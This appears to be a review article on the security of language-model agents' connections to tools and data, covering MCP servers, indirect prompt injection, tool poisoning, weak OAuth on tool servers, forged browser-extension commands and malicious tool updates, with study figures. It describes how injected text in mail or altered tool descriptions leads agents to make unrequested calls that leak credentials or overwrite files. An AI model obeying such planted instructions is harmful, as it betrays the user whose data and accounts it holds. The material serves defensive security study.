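# Security of tool and data connections in language-model agents

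## How agents are connected to tools and data

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs ordinary software to look up a meeting or send a message. An AI agent is a language model that such software, called the agent framework, runs in a loop. The framework builds the model's input, holds the passwords and access tokens, and executes the tool calls in the model's output. A tool can be any operation the framework offers, such as a mail search, a database query, or a command on the user's computer.

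A mail assistant, for example, might be able to read its user's inbox, read and change the calendar, and send mail in the user's name. The user asks it to check whether a colleague, Dana, has confirmed Thursday's meeting and, if so, to add the meeting to the calendar and tell the rest of the team. Even this routine request uses nearly every connection that can fail.

### One request from start to finish

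The framework first combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of every available tool to form the model's input. Each tool's author writes its description, which tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the company's interface builds one system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's own text. OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise states that the definitions go into the system message. Whoever writes a tool description therefore writes into the part of the input that is supposed to carry the most authority. This is harmless when the developer writes all the tools, but much riskier when they come from strangers.

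The model replies with a structured request containing the name of the mail-search tool and arguments such as Dana's address and a date range. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own". The framework reads the request, attaches the user's stored credentials and passes the search to the mail provider. The provider receives a valid access token and returns the messages, but it cannot tell whether the idea for the search came from the user, the model, or a sentence in somebody's email.

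The framework then adds the messages to the existing input and sends all of it back, because the model retains nothing between calls. In the second round the model outputs a request for a calendar entry, in the third a request for an outgoing mail, and in the fourth a closing answer, which ends the loop. When the model composes the mail to the team, the input still contains Dana's message and every other message the search returned. Text from a stranger that arrived in the first round can therefore influence what the assistant sends in the third.

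The natural place to intervene is between the model requesting a tool call and the framework running it. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) catalogues the design decisions behind a desktop agent framework and treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". A permission layer decides whether the call may run, and a sandbox limits what each command can reach through operating-system restrictions. Joshi counts six kinds of input that enter the framework from outside its control: the model's output, content from tools and the web, project files, extensions such as tool servers, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is watching. The mail assistant receives at least the first two every time it runs, and the last once its user schedules it to sort the inbox overnight.

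The rules for these connections are easier to write down than to enforce. Joshi, who built the framework, scored it against a 30-item checklist. It met 11 items and failed 14, and five were not tested. One of the failed items was marking off outside text as data. Because one person rated one product, the results are weak evidence about frameworks in general, but a builder who had written the rules down still missed many of them.

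For some tools, only the model provider can add checks between steps. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and web fetching on its own servers, where the model can search, read and search again before the application developer's software receives anything.

### Hosts, clients and servers

A developer can write the connection to each service by hand or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. MCP provides a common format that lets one agent framework connect to any tool server, which is a program that offers tools or data to an agent.

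Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, here the mail assistant with its framework. It keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent and coordinates the model. The host creates a client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The servers do the specialised work, either as programs on the user's machine or as remote services. The mail assistant would have one client for a mail server and another for a calendar server.

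Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies that the client requests the server's list of tools and receives their names and descriptions. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the result returns to the model through the client. The server may later notify the client that the list has changed, and the client then fetches it again. The tools and their descriptions can therefore differ from what the user saw at installation.

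The protocol's designers wanted servers to be unable to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This keeps the calendar server from opening the inbox by itself, but the host still gathers the output of all servers into one input for the model, so a sentence in a calendar entry can influence a call to the mail server. A March post on tool annotations, the labels a server uses to declare how its tools behave, concludes that risk belongs to the session and not to any single server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Whether a mail-search tool is dangerous depends on what it is combined with. The software developer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. The mail assistant has all three from the start, because an inbox is private but anyone who knows the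 address can send messages to it.

Two further connections, retrieval stores and persistent memory, are easy to overlook because they look like parts of the assistant. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents. Software typically converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages closest to the user's question, and copies their text into the model's input. Persistent memory consists of notes that the agent saves in one session and the framework loads in a later one. Anthropic offers memory as an ordinary tool, and the developer's application does the reading and writing.

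Retrieval and memory can bring text into a request long after it first arrived. If the assistant indexes old mail, a message that arrived in March can enter a request in June. If it saves a note based on that message, the note may remain after the message is deleted, and its wording may not show that an outsider influenced it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) therefore treats retrieval and memory as changeable inputs with their own trust boundaries. A filter that inspects only new mail does not cover text retrieved from the index or from saved notes.

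### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the short units of text that it processes. Providers add markers to show which parts of the sequence came from the developer, which from the user and which from a tool. Training is meant to make the model rank these sources and treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models' internal activations reflect the labels on their input. They trained simple classifiers to identify a text's label from those activations, using the same text under every label so that the wording gave no clue. They then applied the classifiers to text that was phrased like a user's but labelled as tool output. In three models, the classifiers gave such text a 79 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's,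 so style counted for more than the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. Such classifiers need access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed commercial models, so extending the mechanism to the newest of those takes some inference.

Security engineers tend to recognise the problem from databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into an input such as a name field on a web page. The program pastes the fragment into its own query, and the database executes it. The standard defence is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database engine then treats the name as a value, whatever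 characters it contains.

Prompt injection in agents resembles SQL injection in that a system executes as an instruction what should have been data, but agents have no equivalent of parameterised queries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C points out that a database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas for a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". The framework therefore has no separate channel for Dana's message. Training, warnings and markers around outside text are attempts to add the distinction to a mechanism that lacks it, and David C thinks they may never remove the problem as parameterised queries did for SQL injection.

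A second difference would remain even if a model had two channels. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that agents have to take direction from what they read. A model can't use a tool unless the tool's documentation changes its behaviour. A user may well tell the mail assistant to do whatever Dana asks for in her last message, and then the data contains instructions the user wants followed. A database, by contrast, never has to run a customer's surname as a command. Whether a direction to an agent is legitimate or an attack depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and neither can be reliably determined from the text itself.

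### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that it acts for the attacker rather than the user. The attacker needs no access to the agent and can target the mail assistant just by sending a message to the inbox. When the instructions are in a tool description, the attack is called tool poisoning.

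Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of attacks through text that an application fetches, such as web pages, emails, code repositories and document collections. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They sorted the possible harms into data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on applications they had built for the purpose. They also foresaw that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass an injected instruction on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm spreads, and that an instruction copied into memory could survive the session. Their demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible in early 2023, but they did not measure how often an attack succeeds,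 the question that most later work takes up.

The underlying pattern had a name in computer security long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

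No one had broken into anything. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The mail assistant closely fits this definition because it holds the user's right to send mail and reads text from people who lack that right, while the mail provider checks only the credentials.

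Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. David C argues that a language model, unlike the compiler, is an "inherently confusable deputy" for which no such repair exists. That seems right about the model but too pessimistic about the whole agent, since Hardy's remedy changed the authority that came with each request and left the compiler no better at judging file names. David C recommends something similar, a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant built this way could summarise a stranger's message but could not send mail while doing so. The model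 would be as easy to confuse as before, but it would have less authority to misuse. It also could no longer answer strangers on its own, which some users will have wanted it to do.

### Flaws that depend on the model and flaws that do not

Suppose a stranger's message contains instructions to forward private correspondence. If the model treats the message as something to report on, the user reads an odd summary and no data leaves. If the model follows the instructions, the framework sends the mail. This flaw is model-dependent, meaning that it does harm only if the model follows text supplied by an attacker. Using a different model in the same framework may therefore remove the harm or bring it back.

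A model-independent flaw is a flaw in the surrounding software that does harm whatever the model decides about attacker-supplied text. Suppose the calendar server labels one of its tools as read-only, and the framework relies on that label to skip the confirmation it would otherwise ask for. When the user asks what is on for Thursday, the model calls the tool, and the server deletes the week's entries. The model was not following an attacker's instructions, and a more careful model would have made the same call. The Model Context Protocol project warns that an untrusted server can mislabel its tools, and requires clients to distrust such labels unless they trust the server. Missing authentication on a tool server is also a model-independent flaw, since an outsider can then call the server without involving the model.

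Real incidents can mix the two. If an injected instruction leads the assistant to send out the entire mail archive, the flaw counts as model-dependent because the harm required the model to comply, but the assistant's permissions determined how much mail could be exposed.

Defences divide in a similar way, into model-level defences and architectural controls. A model-level defence is training, prompting or filtering meant to make the model ignore injected instructions or to keep them from reaching it. A filter may run as a separate program, but it belongs in this group because it depends on recognising an attack in the text. An architectural control is a rule that software outside the model enforces, even if the model has been misled. For example, the software might let the mail assistant send only to addresses in the user's contacts, whatever the model requests. Christodorescu and colleagues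 distinguish the two by what they can guarantee. If a safeguard makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails, and nobody can prove that a trained model will always apply a policy.

The contacts rule does not stop an injected message from making the agent send something embarrassing to the user's employer, who is in the contacts. It also gets in the way whenever the user has a good reason to write to someone new. Neither the rule nor model-level defences can affect the calendar server, which needs a different control, such as credentials that permit reading but not deleting.

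## Weak authentication and faulty code in tool servers

A tool server can run on the user's own machine, where only the program that started it can communicate with it. An operator can also put the server on the internet, where anyone who finds its address can send it requests, with or without an agent. If an internet-facing server runs its tools for every caller, it is vulnerable regardless of which model the agent uses.

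The Model Context Protocol was developed around local servers, and its first version did not require authentication for remote ones. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, traces many open servers to this history. Local servers needed no login as long as the operating system kept strangers out, and the easiest way to set up a new server still leaves it listening on the network without a login. Padilla compares this to the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which also shipped open by default and left their users with a large clean-up.

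### Servers that require no login

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for traces of the protocol in FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A script attempted the protocol's opening handshake with each, and 7,973 responded as live tool servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false match. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) exposed their tools with no authentication, 2,312 (29.00 per cent) accepted a fixed key or token, and 2,428 (30.45 per cent) used OAuth, a standard for delegated access.

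Padilla drew on eleven sources, including registries of tool servers, software package indexes and public logs of web certificates, and scanned four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. The scans confirmed 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with a purpose-built tool and found that 380 of those tested (91.8 per cent) had no OAuth.

Much of the gap between 40.55 and 91.8 per cent comes from definitions. Padilla's 91.8 per cent counts every server without OAuth, including those protected by a fixed key, while Zhou and colleagues' 40.55 per cent counts only open servers. Adding the fixed-key servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample raises their figure to 69.55 per cent, which leaves a gap of about 22 points. Selection probably explains a good part of the rest. Padilla did not test servers that returned an authentication error during the handshake, as servers that require a login at first contact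 do, so the sample excluded many of the servers most likely to have OAuth.

The order reverses under the narrower definition. In the scan of 21 July, Padilla found that 106 of 464 confirmed servers, about 23 per cent, would run tools without any credential. It is less clear why this share is so far below 40.55 per cent. The two studies used different sources, and Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of network address and port as a separate server, so an operator running many copies was counted many times. When they later examined 1,118 of their OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates.

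Neither sample covers every tool server. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites 12,520 exposed services from a scan by the company Censys in late April, while Padilla cites about 21,000 from a Censys search on 1 May. The number is very unlikely to have grown that much within days, so most of the difference must come from what the searches counted as a tool server. The set of exposed servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, which fits short-lived test deployments and developers' laptops better than established services. Servers that Padilla had rated critical lasted longer, with only 9 of 41 disappearing.

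Leaving out a login can be sensible. A server that searches published documentation, for example, exposes only what is already public, and a login would make it harder to use. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, whose operator had left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses. Zhou and colleagues do not give the size of the selection, so this case cannot show how common such mistakes are. The 40.55 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share of servers in the sample that lacked a login they needed.

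Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating-system commands and required no credential. The count is based on the tools' names, descriptions and declared parameters, and one server can contribute many tools. Some of the tools may run in disposable environments where a stranger could do little damage, but anyone could use the rest without going through a language model.

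### How delegated logins fail

A user could let the mail assistant read a calendar by giving it the calendar password, but the assistant could then do everything the user can until the password changed. OAuth lets the user grant the assistant access without giving it the password. The assistant gets an access token instead, and the calendar service can restrict what the token permits. To get the token, the assistant sends the user's browser to the service's authorization server, where the user logs in and sees a consent page. If the user agrees, the server sends a short-lived code to the assistant's callback address. The assistant exchanges the code for the token and includes the token in later requests.

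To make sure the authorization code reaches the right program, the authorization server has to check that the callback address is the one the client registered. A further check, known as PKCE, stops someone who intercepts only the code from exchanging it. The client generates a random value, sends only a scrambled version of it with the first request, and must send the original to exchange the code.

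This arrangement is harder to secure for tool servers than for ordinary websites. Developers traditionally register their applications by hand with a service such as a calendar. Tool server operators want to accept agent frameworks they have never heard of, so many servers let clients register themselves, a procedure called dynamic client registration. Many servers also handle a second login. For example, a tool server for the note-taking service Notion authenticates the agent framework and separately obtains a Notion token for the user. It then has to keep both authorizations matched to the same person. If it mixes them up, it becomes a confused deputy and gives one user access to another's notes.

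Zhou and colleagues tested how well servers carry out these checks. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. After removing duplicates, broken servers and those that companies restricted to their own staff, they were left with 119 they could test using their own accounts. All 119 had at least one of nine types of flaw.

| Failed check | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Accepted any callback address from an anonymous new client | 114 |
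| Accepted logins with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 |
| Did not show the user where the code would go | 72 |
| Did not hold a client to its registered callback address | 28 |
| Accepted a client identity that nobody had registered | 12 |
| Enforced PKCE towards the agent but omitted it in the second login | 12 |
| Trusted unprotected routing data in the second login | 7 |
| Accepted the same code twice | 6 |
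| Had a missing or predictable value for matching requests to replies | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, although Zhou and colleagues give a total of 325 and do not explain the difference.

Every server tested failed, but the sample contained only servers with dynamic registration, so the finding on the most common flaw can't be generalized to OAuth servers without that feature. The company-restricted servers that dropped out may also be better run than those tested. Most of the flaws do harm only if a user follows a deceptive link and approves the login, and the researchers stopped before taking over any real account. However, they received nine CVE numbers (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), seven of them for unrestricted callback addresses.

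Ordinary websites also often handle OAuth poorly. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. In that test, weakening PKCE worked against 43 per cent of the providers that supported it. The comparable figure for tool servers is 68 per cent, though that is a share of all servers tested, not just those that supported PKCE. This looks like a familiar problem that new and hasty deployments have made worse.

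Developers can address these weaknesses by changing authorization servers to limit which callback addresses a new client may register, refuse logins without PKCE and show the user exactly where the authorization code will be sent. In the protocol's November 2025 revision, the preferred way to identify a client is for its developer to publish its details at a web address, where the server reads them. Dynamic registration remains as a fallback for older software.

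A correctly issued token can still permit too much. A token has a scope, which lists the operations it permits, and an audience, which names the server it is meant for. A token that permits deletion is too broad for an assistant that only reads the calendar. If a server ignores the audience, a token issued for another server also works there. The protocol has required servers to check the audience since June 2025, but it leaves choosing a narrow scope to whoever sets up the connection. Neither study reports how often tokens permit more than the tools need.

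Tool servers also commonly store the authorization from one call and reuse it for the next without checking who is making that call, according to Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues. A later caller may therefore act with the first user's authority, even if the first user's login was sound.

### Unsafe handling of input

Even when a tool server authenticates callers correctly, faulty code can give a permitted caller more access than the tool should offer. Command injection, such as SQL injection, lets part of a caller's text run as a command. Path traversal lets a caller use a file reference that leads outside the folder the tool is supposed to serve. Server-side request forgery lets a caller make the server contact an address that the caller could not reach directly, such as a service on the operator's internal network.

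Padilla's tests flagged command injection on 38 of the 414 servers, server-side request forgery on 29, and manipulation of file or resource references, which includes path traversal, on 24. The tests were automated, and Padilla has not yet measured their error rate. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues' detector raised 379 alarms, of which 54 were false. Padilla's firmer number is the 68 flaws of all kinds that passed one person's manual review and became security advisories. Nineteen of the advisories were public when Padilla wrote, and the rest were under embargo to give maintainers time to fix the flaws.

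In one published case, a server that searched a collection of documents passed the caller's text directly into a database query. Its maintainer has released a patch. Another server, epwforge, fetched any web address a caller supplied, including the address of an internal cloud service that can issue credentials to the machine. A request for that address took 11.9 seconds, while a comparison request took 0.3 seconds. Padilla takes the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the credential service. Padilla retrieved nothing from the service, so the claim that credentials could be stolen is an inference. The fix restricts every call to a list of approved domains, enforced in the server's code.

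In a third case, a server called frootai built its language model's system prompt by inserting callers' text into a template. The patch neutralises the characters that separate the template's parts. This closes the gap Padilla found, but it is a weaker repair than a list of domains because the caller's text still ends up in the prompt and the model still has to treat it as data.

Both studies leave out servers that run locally, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. An outsider normally cannot send requests to a local server and has to get an agent to pass on the harmful input. Whether an attacker can exploit faulty code on that server therefore depends on how well the model resists. Correcting the code helps secure both local and internet-facing servers, while a more resistant model helps only with the local ones, because strangers can call an internet-facing server directly.

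### Components that do not check who is calling

Authentication can also fail between the parts of a single product. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read and act on web pages using the user's logged-in accounts. It accepts some commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. In spring 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension checked which website a command came from but not which program had issued it. Any other extension that could run code on claude.ai could therefore send commands to Claude.

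Anthropic responded in May by restricting such callers to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) observes that this was a real improvement, because an outsider could no longer write the request. But three of the nine tasks read the user's mail, most recent document or calendar, and a click on the website could start them. Another company, Manifold Security, found that the extension did not check whether the click came from the user or from a program, although browsers mark the difference.

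In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10. If the user had switched approval off, the task ran without any prompt, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6. It got the same result when the extension used the Claude models Opus, Sonnet and Fable.

Training the model seems unlikely to help with this flaw. The model receives a task that Anthropic wrote, through the same channel as the user's own requests, so there is no suspicious text for it to notice. A model that refused the task would also have to refuse it when the user really clicked. Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection under a widely used industry list, but this report classifies it as model-independent because the attacker supplies no text for the model to follow. Manifold proposes adding a single line of code that rejects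 generated clicks.

Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and then closed the report, saying that LayerX's earlier report covered the same underlying weakness and "remains open pending a complete fix". In July, Anthropic released version 1.0.80 of the extension, eight versions after the one Manifold had reported. The Hacker News unpacked it and found the check still missing. As of 14 July, the publication had found neither a patch nor a public reply from Anthropic.

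Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August, does not mention Manifold's finding. It reports that injected instructions now succeed in almost none of the company's tests, and it describes a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request. Neither addresses a forged click, because the classifier would compare the action with the forged request. The same release lets Claude approve its own actions when the classifier labels them safe. A person is therefore less likely to see a task before it runs, which makes the origin of the request more important.

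Other vendors have made similar mistakes. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes work by the company Forever Security on five products, including Claude in Chrome. Each assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, and an ordinary browser extension could send commands through that page. The effects depended on what the assistant was able to do. In Chrome, the extension could read files on the computer and turn on the camera. In Perplexity's Comet, it could read files and direct the agent, while in Edge it could direct the agent but not read files.

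Google fixed its flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July, both through browser updates. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account. All five attacks were demonstrations and required the user to have already installed the attacker's extension. Such an extension can do a good deal of harm without any assistant, so these flaws should be judged by what the assistant adds, such as access to local files that a web extension should never have.

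A related feature, Claude Dispatch, gave a web page even more reach. It let users send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer, and it accepted commands from any logged-in session on claude.ai. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that Anthropic accepted the finding as valid and decided to retire the feature. Weizman argues that a logged-in web session does not show that the user authorized a command on their machine, a principle that would also cover the forged click.

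### The protocol revision of July 2026

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol changed when tool servers have to make these checks. Previously, a client and a server opened a session with a handshake, and later requests belonged to that session. The revision removes sessions. According to Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of a server can answer it. This makes large services easier to run, but a server can no longer check a caller once at the start of a session and rely on the result afterwards.

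Servers still need to keep some information between calls, such as which report a user is halfway through. Under the new version, they can issue a handle, a string that the client sends back with later requests. Handles pass through the conversation, where injected instructions might expose or replace them. Kale warns that a stolen handle works as a credential, but this is true only if the server doesn't check, on every request, that the handle belongs to the authenticated caller. Developers have to write that check themselves. They also have to tie long-running jobs to a user's identity, because there is no longer a connection to tie them to.

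The revision also lets servers supply small web interfaces that appear inside the user's AI application. If a server stores one user's text and displays it to another without cleaning it, a script hidden in the text can run in the second user's interface. The application limits the damage by confining these interfaces to a sandbox, but the server's developer is still responsible for cleaning the text.

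Kale also lists the audience check on tokens among the revision's requirements, although Zhou and colleagues date that requirement to June 2025. The protocol has included OAuth rules for authenticating callers since March 2025, but it does not require every server to authenticate them. In September 2026, Kale still described the protocol as requiring no authentication by default.

The four main software kits for building clients and servers supported the new version on the day of its release, so it spread quickly. Padilla's last scan took place four days before the release, and Zhou and colleagues' study dates from May, so neither can show how many servers now check every request. The servers most at risk are probably those that used to check callers properly at the start of a session, if their developers have updated the software kit without moving the check.

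## Tools that change after they have been approved

Authentication identifies who is calling a tool server, but not whether the server still runs the code that someone checked before installing it. Most third-party tools are ordinary software packages whose developers release new versions, often every few days. An agent framework that trusted the old version usually trusts the new one too.

### From publication to update

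Suppose the mail assistant's user wants to add a newsletter tool that a stranger wrote. The stranger has uploaded the code to a package registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript software, and has listed the tool's server in the official MCP Registry. According to Model Context Protocol, each entry in the MCP Registry contains no code, only the server's name, a short description, and either the location of its package or the web address of a remote server. The MCP Registry checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name, but it leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Under Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, a security vulnerability is not grounds for removing a server.

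When a user allows a model to call a tool, the framework usually stores that permission under the tool's name. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that asked the user to approve a tool again after an update let it accept more kinds of input, though they could not determine this for two of the eight. The code editor VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. One software kit can flag any change to a tool, but only if the developer turns on the check.

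How an update arrives depends on where the server runs. For a local server, the framework may fetch the latest package when it restarts the server. For a remote server, the operator changes the program on its own machines, and the user downloads nothing. Model Context Protocol forbids publishers from changing the details of a version once it is in the registry, but for a remote server the main detail is an address, and the program behind it can change at any time. Model Context Protocol also explains that the registry does not check whether the publisher controls that address.

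Version numbers are a poor guide to what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated recorded calls to tools on 16 servers for more than two months. From the 22nd day onward, the same seven tools gave different answers than at the start, although no server's recorded version had changed.

An update can change the tool description, the code, or both. Malicious text in the description is a model-dependent flaw because the model reads it. Malicious code is a model-independent flaw, since the model never sees the code, which can do whatever the server's permissions allow between receiving a call and returning a result. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, adds that a server can redirect its traffic to another address or use a malicious version of a package it depends on. These flaws are also model-independent because the model sees neither change.

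### A malicious update to a mail tool

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. Someone impersonating the company published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which Postmark says it had no part in. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 added code that sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside server. Users learned of the theft in September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists version 1.0.16 as the one that turned malicious.

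The agent's side of the exchange looked normal. The model called the tool to send an email, the tool sent it, and the model received a confirmation. The security company Koi discovered the change and found that it was one added line. A model trained to resist injected instructions would have made the same call, because the exchange contained no injected instructions.

Koi's estimate of the damage, about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, is a guess based on the assumption that a fifth of the tool's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious release to 17 September. If those dates are right, the 15 harmless versions appeared within about two days, not over the months in which Koi says the tool earned its users' trust.

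The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this did not remove copies that users had already installed. Each user had to remove the tool and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through the email.

### Altered code and altered descriptions in seven frameworks

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether seven agent frameworks would stop an update that changed a tool after its approval. The researchers wrote a small tool that tidies up text. After a harmless version passed a code review, they replaced it with an altered one, using each framework's own way of loading updates.

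In one condition, the altered code carried out an unauthorized operation itself while doing its normal job. In the other, an altered description contained a request for the model to make an extra tool call. The main comparison used a file of made-up credentials, and an attempt succeeded only if the whole file reached a receiver that the researchers controlled. They ran 100 tasks for each combination of framework and model setting. The table shows the percentage of those tasks in which the attack succeeded, first for altered code and then for altered descriptions. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

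| Framework | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking off | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 100 / 26 | 100 / 21 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Codex CLI | 100 / 40 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 94 / 0 |
| Claude Code | 99 / 100 | 99 / 49 | 96 / 29 | 100 / 0 |
| OpenCode | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 100 / 20 | 99 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
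| Pi | 100 / 0 | 94 / 1 | 99 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Goose | 100 / 20 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Altered code succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of tasks in each of the 28 pairings. Altered descriptions succeeded in 0 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the pairing, and never succeeded in 19 of the pairings.

Altered code needs only a correct tool call from the model, which the user's task already requires. In the four pairings where altered code succeeded in 80 per cent of tasks, the agent also completed 80 per cent of the users' tasks. This suggests that the attack failed because the agent failed to use the tool properly, not because a model detected the attack. The researchers observed this directly with another tool, which computes statistics from tables. In 33 calls the model passed on malformed data, and the tool stopped before doing either its normal job or the unauthorized one.

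An attack that alters a tool's description works only if the model takes a further step that the user never asked for. Whether it does depends on the framework as well as the model. Across three kinds of unauthorized operation, GLM-5.3-Flash made the additional call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode, although both frameworks had passed it the altered description. Kan and colleagues think the frameworks' prompts may influence whether a model treats such text as part of the normal procedure. Within Claude Code, the attack's success rate was 100 per cent with GLM and zero with DeepSeek when thinking was switched on.

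The percentages for descriptions are less precise than 100 tasks per pairing would suggest. The researchers ran the tasks in five rounds of 20, and all the attempts in a round often had the same result. The 20 per cent for Goose, for example, comes from one round in which every attempt succeeded and four in which none did.

A low success rate can also understate the harm an attack does. In another test, the attacker's goal was to replace a research note with particular text. Altered descriptions achieved this in 14.4 per cent of tasks, but they led the model to overwrite the note in 42.4 per cent, mostly with the wrong text, and each time the user would have lost the original.

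The altered code nearly always worked, as expected, since the researchers wrote it and the frameworks ran it. It is more useful to know that none of the seven frameworks examined the new version or withdrew the old permission. Kan and colleagues also submitted the altered versions for review before first use, using a reviewer they had added themselves. The reviewer stopped the altered code in all 105 rounds and the altered descriptions in 95 of 105. This result does not describe the frameworks' default behaviour, but it shows that an effective check can still offer no protection later if it runs only once. A check before first use is better suited to tools that are malicious from the start, such as the Claude Code extension on the Cursor code editor's marketplace described in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

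The study is limited because the researchers wrote the tools, used isolated test data and tried only three models, all small or mid-sized. None came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the Claude Code row doesn't show how a Claude model would behave. The researchers also installed the updates themselves, and their test software approved individual calls whenever a framework required it. The results therefore don't show how often malicious updates reach users, or how often a person would refuse one. A stronger model might well change the figures for descriptions, but it is unlikely to lower those for code, because it should be at least as good at calling the tool.

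### How often registered servers change

Renewed checks are practical only if tools don't change too often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the official registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1 per cent of those 8,900 had changed their description, package or remote address between versions. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Kraishan also found that 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

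The 51.1 per cent figure covers only servers with several versions, and it comes to about 21 per cent of the whole registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9 per cent of entries changed within 30 days. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes. Kraishan notes that servers that changed typically did so on the day they first appeared, and concludes that a review at installation is typically out of date at once. That conclusion follows only for people who install a server on its first day, and Bharti's figures are a better guide for everyone else.

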